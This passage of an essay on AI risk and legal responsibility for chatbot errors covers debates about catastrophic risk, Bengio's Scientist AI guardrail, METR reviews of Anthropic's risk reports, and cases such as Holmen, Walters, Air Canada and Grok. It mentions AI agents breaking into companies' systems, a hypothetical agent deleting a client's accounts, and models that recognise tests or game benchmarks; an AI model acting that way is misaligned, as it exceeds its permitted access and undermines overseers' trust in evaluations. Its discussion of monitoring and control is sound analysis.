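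Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, objects that the theory is unfalsifiable. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reprints the company's essay with comments. The objection has some force, because Yudkowsky and Soares aren't reassured by how helpful today's chatbots are. They argue that a more capable system would have options that these chatbots lack, so it is hard to say what would count against the theory short of a superhuman AI that leaves people alone. But parts of the theory can be tested before then. It implies, for example, that training on one task can create unwanted dispositions elsewhere, and experiments on emergent misalignment found this effect when they could have found none.

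Carlini takes a middle position. Carlini considers human extinction less likely than the other harms, and expects those to come first, because a system able to wipe out humanity would need a good deal of agency and intelligence. That order assumes gradual progress. Carlini concedes that if an AI improved itself to a superhuman level within days or weeks, nobody would have time to learn from the smaller disasters.

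### The stochastic parrots authors on the call for a pause

The people who coined "stochastic parrot" never took the term to mean "harmless". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, cited their paper in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On March 31 Gebru, Bender and colleagues distanced themselves from the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023).

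They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but rejected the "fearmongering and AI hype" about "imagined 'powerful digital minds'" (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They wrote that the real harms are already present and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege that some people don't have (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

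Their statement makes two points. The first is that companies are responsible for what their systems do. This doesn't depend on the systems being mindless, since a company would be at least as responsible if it released an agent with bad dispositions. The second is that talk of machine minds draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. This is a political claim, and it could be true even if the warnings about future systems were also true. Carlini sees present and future harms as points on one spectrum and would like the people concerned about each to work together.

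It was reasonable to call human-competitive intelligence "imagined" in March 2023, but the word poorly describes language models' mathematical ability in late 2026. The agents that broke into companies' systems that year also caused present-day harm.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also want to shift the discussion from minds to society. They call the view of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and compare the models with writing, print and internet search, which let people use information that others have gathered. The comparison works well for a chatbot that answers questions, but less well for an agent that spends thirty hours trying to get into a database. Cultural technologies are also not necessarily safe, since print changed religion and politics across Europe.

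### AI as Normal Technology

People can doubt the most alarming warnings about AI without a theory of what language models are. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did so in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and they expect its effects to take decades, because a new method becomes useful only after people build products with it and organizations change how they work.

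Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from the power people give it. They argue that nobody would put an AI in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable in less important jobs, and that those jobs would expose a system that takes instructions too literally. This is their reply to the standard catastrophe story, in which an AI wrecks the world by following a careless instruction literally. They also favour defences outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so a mail provider's filters may stop more phishing than the model's refusals.

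Warnings can still be useful. Narayanan told Fortune that AI will do for cognitive work what cranes did for physical work. Narayanan thinks technology has generally turned out well, but only because "a lot of people" worried about what could go wrong and regulation came in time.

The weakest part of the position is the assumption that AI systems will get power only after people trust them. Carlini expects low costs to tempt ordinary businesses to deploy systems before they are ready. The break-ins of 2026 also count against the assumption, because the models got into outside companies' computers without anyone having decided to trust them with access. Slow spread of AI through the economy would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Both sides can observe whether that happens, which makes this disagreement much more useful than one about whether models "really" understand.

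### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, accepts part of the no-danger argument. He thinks a system that only predicted would be safer than an agent, but that today's assistants aren't such systems because their training teaches them to imitate and please people. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed building a system that only predicts, which they call Scientist AI. That June, he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

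One part of the design generates theories that might explain the data and gives each a probability. The other answers questions by combining the theories according to their probabilities, so its answer is uncertain wherever plausible theories disagree. The system also has to distinguish "somebody wrote that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe". An ordinary language model learns to continue what people write, and it can pick up their aims in the process.

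Scientist AI could help researchers directly, or it could act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before each action, the predictor would estimate the probability that it would cause harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high. The threshold would have to be very strict for an agent that takes many actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail allows any action with up to a 0.1% chance of harm, up to ten harmful actions a day could get through on average, even if every estimate is right.

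The main theoretical objection is that predictions can change what they predict. Imagine a system that publishes forecasts about a bank. If it announces a 5% chance of failure, customers stay calm and the bank fails 5% of the time. If it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the average prediction loss, calculated the same way as for tokens, is about 0.20 for the 5% forecast and 0.06 for the 99% forecast. If developers scored the system on what happened after people had read its forecasts, training to reduce this loss would favour the 99% forecast, even though publishing it makes the bank much more likely to fail.

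Pretraining on existing text doesn't create this incentive. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested avoiding it by scoring a predictor only on forecasts that nobody reads. The system would then estimate what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This removes the reward for steering, but users would still have to work out how publishing the forecast would change the outcome. If they want a forecast that stays accurate after publication, both 5% and 99% qualify, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the system gives.

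A predictor also stops being harmless when somebody uses it in a loop, asking which action would most probably bring about some result, carrying it out, and asking again. The goal would be the user's, so this would be misuse, and Bengio's design would need restrictions on who could ask what. His proposal is still a useful correction to the no-danger argument, because engineers would have to design and test for the absence of goals.

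### What a reassurance has to show

In 2019 Carlini attended a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss the dangers of GPT-2. Carlini was there for Google and intended to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but Carlini now says "I was right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, and that was no reason to expect later models to be harmless too.

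Anthropic's case that its current models are safe enough is far more detailed than "it only predicts text". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about the danger that misaligned models might act against human interests, and none of them is that Claude only predicts text. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. Others concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models did misbehave. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

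In October 2026, three researchers at the evaluator METR reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was "relatively lightweight" and used only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

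So the reassurance depends mostly on what the models can't do, and it lasts only while they can't do it. Evaluators are finding these limits harder to check. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities with those tasks. METR still judged, based partly on trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

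The same difficulty affects the related risk that AI will automate AI research and speed up its own development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report of February 2026 didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. The models had become too capable for the company's tests, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. By November, METR had had much more access, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

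Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Cotra had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may only have learned to do well on the benchmark. Until there are better methods, Cotra wants outside scientists to be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions.

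## The excuse that errors are inherent in a text predictor

When a chatbot says something false about a person, its maker can answer that the system only predicts text, so some mistakes are inevitable. OpenAI tells its customers something similar. Its help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the model uses patterns from its training "to predict the next most likely word", with "an inherent element of randomness" in how it responds. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) attributes inaccurate output about people and facts to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning".

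OpenAI makes the point most plainly in its *Europe privacy policy*, updated on August 24, 2026. It says that ChatGPT works by "predicting the words most likely to appear next", and that these words "may not be the most factually accurate". It tells users not to rely on its models for factual accuracy. The version for the rest of the world had the same wording in March 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer*.

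OpenAI describes ChatGPT less modestly when explaining why its answers aren't copies of its training text. On the same help page, it compares the model to a teacher who has studied for years and can explain concepts "by understanding the relationships between ideas". Both descriptions could be accurate, but OpenAI uses the more modest one to explain why answers vary.

As a warning, "likely words may be false" is true and useful. It becomes an excuse when someone adds that the company therefore isn't to blame. The full argument would be:

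1. The model's output is probabilistic.
2. So nobody can eliminate its errors.
3. The company tells users this.
4. So the company isn't at fault when an error harms someone.

OpenAI doesn't make the argument in this form, but its terms come close to the conclusion. Outside Europe, users accept that they rely on output at their "sole risk", and OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater.

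### This error, this rate, this use

Randomness isn't the reason a chatbot gives false answers. In OpenAI's example, the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned" could end in "right", "around" or "back". Choosing among these at random does no harm because all three are fine. If a model gives a wrong birthday a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, sampling at random produces the wrong date 60% of the time. Always taking the most probable answer removes the randomness but produces the wrong date every time.

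Saying that ChatGPT writes likely words also leaves out that OpenAI made those words likely by training it. If ChatGPT is more likely to invent a biography than to write "I don't know", OpenAI is partly responsible, especially if Kalai and colleagues are right that developers' tests reward guessing.

Even if no one can eliminate every error, a company might have been able to prevent a particular one. Some patients get infections no matter how careful a hospital is, but this doesn't excuse a surgeon who didn't wash their hands.

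The rate of errors matters too. Suppose two chatbots each answer a million questions a day about named people. One gets 1% of the answers wrong and the other 0.1%, which is the lowest rate anyone knows how to achieve. Both makers can truthfully say that errors are inherent in the technology, but this accounts for only 1,000 of the first chatbot's 10,000 daily errors. Its maker still has to explain the other 9,000.

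Companies also choose what a model is used for. A tendency to make things up does little harm when the model writes bedtime stories. A company that lets the same model answer questions about private citizens from memory has chosen to do so, and could have had it search the web first or decline to answer.

Warning users about errors helps them, because they can check an answer before acting on it. It does much less for the person the answer is about, who may never have used ChatGPT or agreed to its terms.

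OpenAI's contracts show that the description doesn't determine who pays. Its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same sentence about the probabilistic nature of machine learning, but in them OpenAI promises consumers "reasonable skill and care", acknowledges that their legal rights stand whatever the contract says, and applies the $100 limit only to business use. It also accepts responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the customer signed up, and a company that warns everyone about false output will find it hard to call such output unforeseeable. The technology is the same under both sets of terms, which differ because of consumer law.

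### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been in the public eye, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies were in a pond near their home in Trondheim, and had tried to murder a third. It added that he had been sentenced to 21 years, the maximum in Norway.

Nobody has accused Holmen of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to a real one. Those details make the answer worse than pure fiction, because a neighbour who read it would recognize him.

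On March 20, 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct it when it isn't.

In its *Complaint* (2025), noyb quotes OpenAI's clause about the probabilistic nature of machine learning and argues that it amounts to an admission that the model "cannot comply with the principle of accuracy". If the law requires accuracy, a company that says its product cannot meet that requirement has helped to prove the case against itself. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, said in the group's *AI hallucinations* (2025) that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away".

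OpenAI and noyb largely agree about the technology. noyb also writes that chatbots "merely predict the next most likely word" and that they regularly make up stories as a result. But noyb uses this description to argue that regulators should act, while OpenAI gives it as a reason for users to be careful.

noyb's reading goes further than the clause does, though. OpenAI wrote that output may be inaccurate "in some situations", and the GDPR asks for reasonable steps, which a company could take and still make mistakes. So a regulator would have to examine what OpenAI did. Here noyb has better evidence than the clause. Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got a standard reply. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, noyb reports, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. OpenAI's current policy still makes corrections depend partly on "the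 technical capabilities of our models".

European regulators had already rejected part of the excuse. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reports that in May 2024 a taskforce of the EU's data protection authorities agreed that ChatGPT may make things up "due to the probabilistic nature of the system". The taskforce found that OpenAI's warnings help people to interpret the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". According to Mondaq's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, it also expects OpenAI to inform users properly about the probabilistic nature of the output, and puts the burden on the company to prove that its measures work. OpenAI therefore has a legal reason to describe ChatGPT as a predictor, but the description doesn't fulfil its other duties.

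An OpenAI spokesperson told Davies in *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint* that the company keeps looking for ways to reduce hallucinations. The spokesperson added that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT from before it gained an online search that improves accuracy. OpenAI's reply didn't claim that the error was unavoidable. noyb confirms that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after this change. The newer version also predicts tokens, so prediction alone didn't make the false story inevitable.

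noyb argues that the false information could remain inside the model, so the change may not satisfy the law. That is uncertain, because a hallucination is new content rather than a repetition of wrong training data, as Jansen notes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. The model may never have stored a sentence about Holmen and a pond that could be deleted. noyb also demands that OpenAI retrain the model to answer accurately about him, which avoids this problem.

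Jansen also raises the prior question of whether a hallucinated statement about a real person is personal data at all. In Jansen's view, that depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Holmen would have a good case by that test, because ChatGPT presented the story as news and gave his full name and home town.

Nobody has ruled on the complaint yet. noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it. noyb had argued that Norway could handle the case because the American company runs the model and the Irish office mostly does sales, but Ireland's data protection authority had become the lead regulator by the end of June 2025.

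### Walters v. OpenAI

A court in the US state of Georgia has ruled on a similar falsehood. OpenAI won, but on narrower grounds than the excuse would need. On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights news site, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. He pasted parts of the court filing into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately.

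He then started a new chat and pasted only a link to the filing. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links. After further attempts, it described a nonexistent lawsuit in which the foundation's founder accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

The model predicted tokens in both chats, so prediction can't explain why one summary was right and the other wrong. The model had the text in the first chat but not in the second, where it correctly refused at first and then answered anyway. If it had kept refusing, it would not have invented anything about Walters.

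OpenAI used the inherent-error argument in court. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), the company's lawyers quoted an expert witness, Christopher Jules White, who explained that models write by predicting which words come next. White called it "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" that a model might go wrong, and said that no developer could check every answer for accuracy as the model wrote it. But the lawyers also wrote that the outcome would be the same for "a newspaper, book, or blog", and most of their case was about Riehl, Walters and the warnings on the screen.

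The court decided for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, without a trial. It gave three independent reasons: the output had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI wasn't at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover.

A statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as fact. Riehl had seen a press release about the real lawsuit and had the filing. He had caught ChatGPT giving "flat-out fictional" answers before, and a warning about inaccurate information was directly below the box he typed in. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have believed it without checking. The disclaimers counted because of their effect on this reader, so they might count for less with someone who trusted the answer.

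On the question of fault, Walters tried to use OpenAI's disclaimers against it, much as noyb did. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) compared the company to a "neighborhood gossip" who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but" and then repeats the rumour. It also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

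A gossip knows which rumour they are passing on, so the comparison, though clever, is imperfect. Because Walters was a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", which means that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The court required evidence about the particular output. According to the ruling, as quoted by the think tank AEI, Walters had no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.

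The court found that Walters would have lost even under the easier test of negligence, which asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. The court replied that this would be strict liability, which applies no matter how careful the defendant was. If knowing that a product can err were enough, a company that removed 90% of its errors would be as liable for the next one as a company that removed none. Under that rule, the court wrote, a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all". *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, quotes these passages at length.

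A company that had done nothing about errors would get little help from this ruling, even if its model predicted tokens the same way as OpenAI's. The court relied on White's evidence that OpenAI had gone to "great lengths" to reduce hallucinations, which Walters didn't try to rebut. He also offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently.

Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law required before he could seek punitive damages.

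### How little the ruling settles

*Walters* is a trial court decision and doesn't bind other courts. Each of the three reasons was enough to decide the case, so it is hard to tell how a claimant who was weak on only one of them would do. The post on Eric Goldman's blog calls the lawsuit "terrible" and draws only limited lessons from it. It points out that if disclaimers always prevent a statement from being defamatory, every such lawsuit will fail. It also notes that OpenAI is dominant enough to more or less set the industry standard by which a court would judge its care.

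A claimant would have a stronger case if the reader believed the accusation and fired them over it, or if a newspaper repeated it. Tedone (2026), a lawyer in London, expects such cases to be the real test in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, and adds that disclaimers may carry less weight as people come to trust AI at work. This puts companies in an awkward position, because they advertise their models as reliable but their legal defence depends on users doubting them.

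In England, Walters would probably have lost for a different reason. A claimant there must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult when the only reader didn't believe the statement. English courts would also have to decide who, if anyone, counts as the publisher of a chatbot's answer.

Whether the company knew about the particular falsehood would also matter. OpenAI first heard of the error about Walters when he sued. Someone who reports a false statement and then sees the chatbot repeat it can argue that the company knew, as the activist Robby Starbuck does in his suit against Google.

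In June 2026, the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) described newer lawsuits over AI summaries that allegedly overstated accusations in real documents, rather than inventing them. In one, a court had ruled against a man for failing to register securities but had left accusations of fraud undecided. People often sue newspapers over this kind of error, and courts have never needed a theory of how reporters produce sentences to decide those cases.

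### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Word prediction can't explain why the posts began when they did, because Grok was already writing likely words the week before, and the internet already had plenty of hateful ones.

According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI had instructed Grok over the preceding weekend not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. xAI added this line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's message, and removed it on the day of the posts.

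xAI later gave a more detailed account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. Late on July 7, a software update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. One of them, quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The old instructions also led it to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

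This is a much better explanation than word prediction because someone could test it. xAI could give the same model the same posts with and without the old instructions and compare the replies. It would also help to test the weekend's new line separately, since the two changes came within days of each other.

xAI's account isn't complete either. The company described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Yet most people who are told to be blunt don't start praising Hitler, and a better-trained model wouldn't either. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed along with its instructions. Musk gave a third explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user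 prompts", which moves some of the blame to users.

These explanations differ on who was responsible and what xAI should fix. xAI chose the instructions and the training, while users wrote the prompts. Saying "it predicts the next word" doesn't identify anyone responsible. It also suggests no fix, because xAI can't stop a language model from predicting words. xAI did, however, remove the old code and publish Grok's new instructions.

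### What four kinds of legal rule ask

Whether "errors are inherent" helps a company depends on the question that the law asks.

| Kind of rule | What it asks | How far "errors are inherent" helps the company |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, such as actual malice | Did the company know that this statement was false, or recklessly disregard whether it was true? | A good deal, unless it knew about the particular statement |
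| Negligence | Did the company take reasonable care? | Only for errors that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented |
| Accuracy, as in the GDPR | Is the personal data accurate, and did the company take every reasonable step to correct it? | Little, and it may count as an admission |
| Product liability | Was the product defective, and did the defect cause a kind of damage that the law covers? | Little, because the company's care isn't the issue |

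American lawyers often explain reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's rule of thumb that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average. Suppose that checking a chatbot's accusations of crime costs one cent for every question about a named person, and that in every 100,000 such questions the check prevents one false accusation that would have done $5,000 of harm. The check prevents five cents of harm per question on average, so it would be careless to leave it out, even though some false accusations will still get through.

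Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, even if its maker was careful. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the damage, but courts can presume some of this when the technology makes it too hard to prove.

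The directive leaves less room for the excuse than the other rules do. According to its preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also can't limit its liability to the injured person by contract, so a $100 cap would have no effect. A maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove this defence. But a company that has warned about hallucinations for years could hardly argue that they were impossible to discover.

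The directive would have been of little help to Holmen or Walters, because it covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal files, but not damage to reputation alone. A user whom a chatbot told to take a dangerous dose of medicine would be a more likely claimant.

Even that user might have trouble, because the preamble also states that information isn't a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the older directive on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that the chatbot's answers are information too. The injured user could reply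 that a newspaper only carries advice somebody else wrote, whereas an AI system produces the advice itself.

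## The excuse that the system acted by itself

A company can use the idea that an AI system produces its own advice as an excuse, arguing that the company did nothing wrong because the system acted by itself. The company is then treating the system as a separate person, unlike in the excuse about text prediction, where it treats the system as a mechanism that nobody can perfect.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

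On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could still claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that gave the opposite policy. Moffatt paid a little over 1,600 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the discount. Air Canada refused, though one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

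Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada case is famous for the phrase "separate legal entity", which was the tribunal's description of the airline's argument. According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill, quotes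 a BBC story that wrongly attributes the phrase to the airline.

The argument, as Rivers reports it, is broader than the famous version because it also covers human employees. It therefore doesn't depend on the chatbot having any agency. If it were right, Air Canada wouldn't be responsible for what its ticket desk staff told customers either.

Rivers replied that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", and that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. This description is deflationary, but it concerns the chatbot's place in the business rather than how it works. Rivers could hardly have relied on how it worked, because Air Canada provided no information about that. A spokesperson later said that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI was available, according to National Magazine's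 *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. So the best-known case about a chatbot's false promise probably didn't involve a language model.

Older rulings reached similar results through riskier reasoning. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman quotes a Canadian judgment that makes people responsible for what their computers do because a tool has no "independent volition of its own". In 1972, an American court likewise held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to. If liability depended on the machine having no will, a company could try to escape liability by showing that its machine had one, a defense that Rivers's reasoning doesn't offer.

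### California's rule against "the AI did it"

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars this excuse in lawsuits. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law doesn't deny that a system can act with some independence, since it defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy".

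Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. Suppose that a bookkeeping firm tells an AI agent to tidy a client's files, and the agent deletes the client's accounts. The firm can't argue that the agent decided to do this by itself. But it can still try to show that:

- the accounts were already unreadable because the client's disk had failed (causation)
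- nobody could reasonably have expected the agent to delete anything (foreseeability)
- the client had ignored repeated reminders to keep a backup (comparative fault)

The foreseeability defence partly restores the old excuse, since a firm can replace "nobody told it to do that" with "nobody could have expected it to do that". The second claim is harder to sustain, because the firm has to produce evidence about what it knew and how it tested the agent. Each publicized incident makes it harder still. After AI agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026, few firms can plausibly say they never imagined an agent exceeding its task. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

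The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. State Senate amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available, according to a California Legislature analysis (2025).

The law changes less than its supporters' language suggests. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the "autonomous AI" defence, and the law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected it anyway. Injured people must still prove their case, and the law doesn't make companies liable for harm that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented. Its main practical effect may be on businesses that buy AI, such as a chatbot, from someone else. They can blame the supplier, but they can't argue that the AI acted by itself.

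### Grok's apology

Outside court, blame can fall on a chatbot without its maker saying anything. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualized images, and it did, in some cases with pictures of minors. News outlets then reported that Grok had apologized. A Reuters story, which Deccan Herald ran as *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of minors in minimal clothing*, quoted the chatbot as saying "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Reuters emailed xAI, Grok's maker, and received the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

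Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reprints the requests behind Grok's apology. One user asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", and it did. When asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok dismissed the image as "just pixels" and signed off "Unapologetically, Grok".

In *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, the journalist Parker Molloy argued that headlines about Grok's apology let xAI's executives avoid responsibility. Molloy reasoned that Grok can't apologize or blame anyone because language models only predict likely next tokens. Molloy is right about xAI, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that premise. If a stranger had persuaded an xAI intern to write an apology, it wouldn't have been a company statement either, because nobody with authority had approved it. If xAI's management had approved and published Grok's note, it would have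 been a company statement even though a language model wrote it.

If a chatbot produces regret or defiance depending on which one someone asks for, readers can't learn from either reply what the company thinks or whether it is fixing anything. The pair of replies is better evidence of this than any theory of language models. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, compares the coverage to quoting Google's search results as an official statement by Google. Lorenz also quotes the technology reporter Casey Newton, who had some sympathy for journalists with no other comment to print. But they could have printed xAI's dismissive email, which was its only official response at the time.

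A company can be responsible for how its chatbot's statements affect people who rely on them, even when those statements are worthless as evidence of what happened inside the company. Air Canada had to pay because its chatbot was wrong. Holding the airline to what its chatbot wrote is therefore consistent with saying that Grok's words weren't xAI's.

Calling Grok a next-token predictor corrects the mistake of blaming Grok itself, but it doesn't establish who is to blame. In its statement of January 3, X treated Grok as a tool and put the responsibility on users. It said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences "as if they upload illegal content", according to a legal scholar's article in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Users who made such requests deserve blame, but X only hosts the pictures people upload, whereas xAI's model made these pictures.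 DiResta and Szóka (2026) point out in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* that the American law that shields platforms from liability for other people's content doesn't cover content they help to create.

Elon Musk later blamed "adversarial hacking" as well and promised to fix any bugs. xAI first restricted image generation to paying users and then, two weeks into the scandal, announced technical measures against sexualized images. The measures didn't stop all such images, but they show that the company had options. Comparing the model to a simple tool like a pencil understates what xAI could have done, because a developer can train a model to refuse some requests or add a filter that blocks them.

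### The chatbot as a witness against its maker

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, has used a chatbot's statements about itself for the opposite purpose, to blame its maker. He is suing Google for defamation over 22 statements that its AI tools produced between August and October 2025. They included accusations of rape, a nonexistent criminal record and a story about shooting a man in the leg. Google doesn't claim any of them are true.

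Starbuck's complaint also relies on two "admissions" generated by Google's AI. One was that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, which would help show that other people had seen the falsehoods. The other was that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically. That would help show "actual malice", the knowing or reckless falsehood that Starbuck, as a public figure, has to prove.

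Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe an AI that he himself says constantly makes things up about him. It also argued that the statement about bias came from manipulative prompts.

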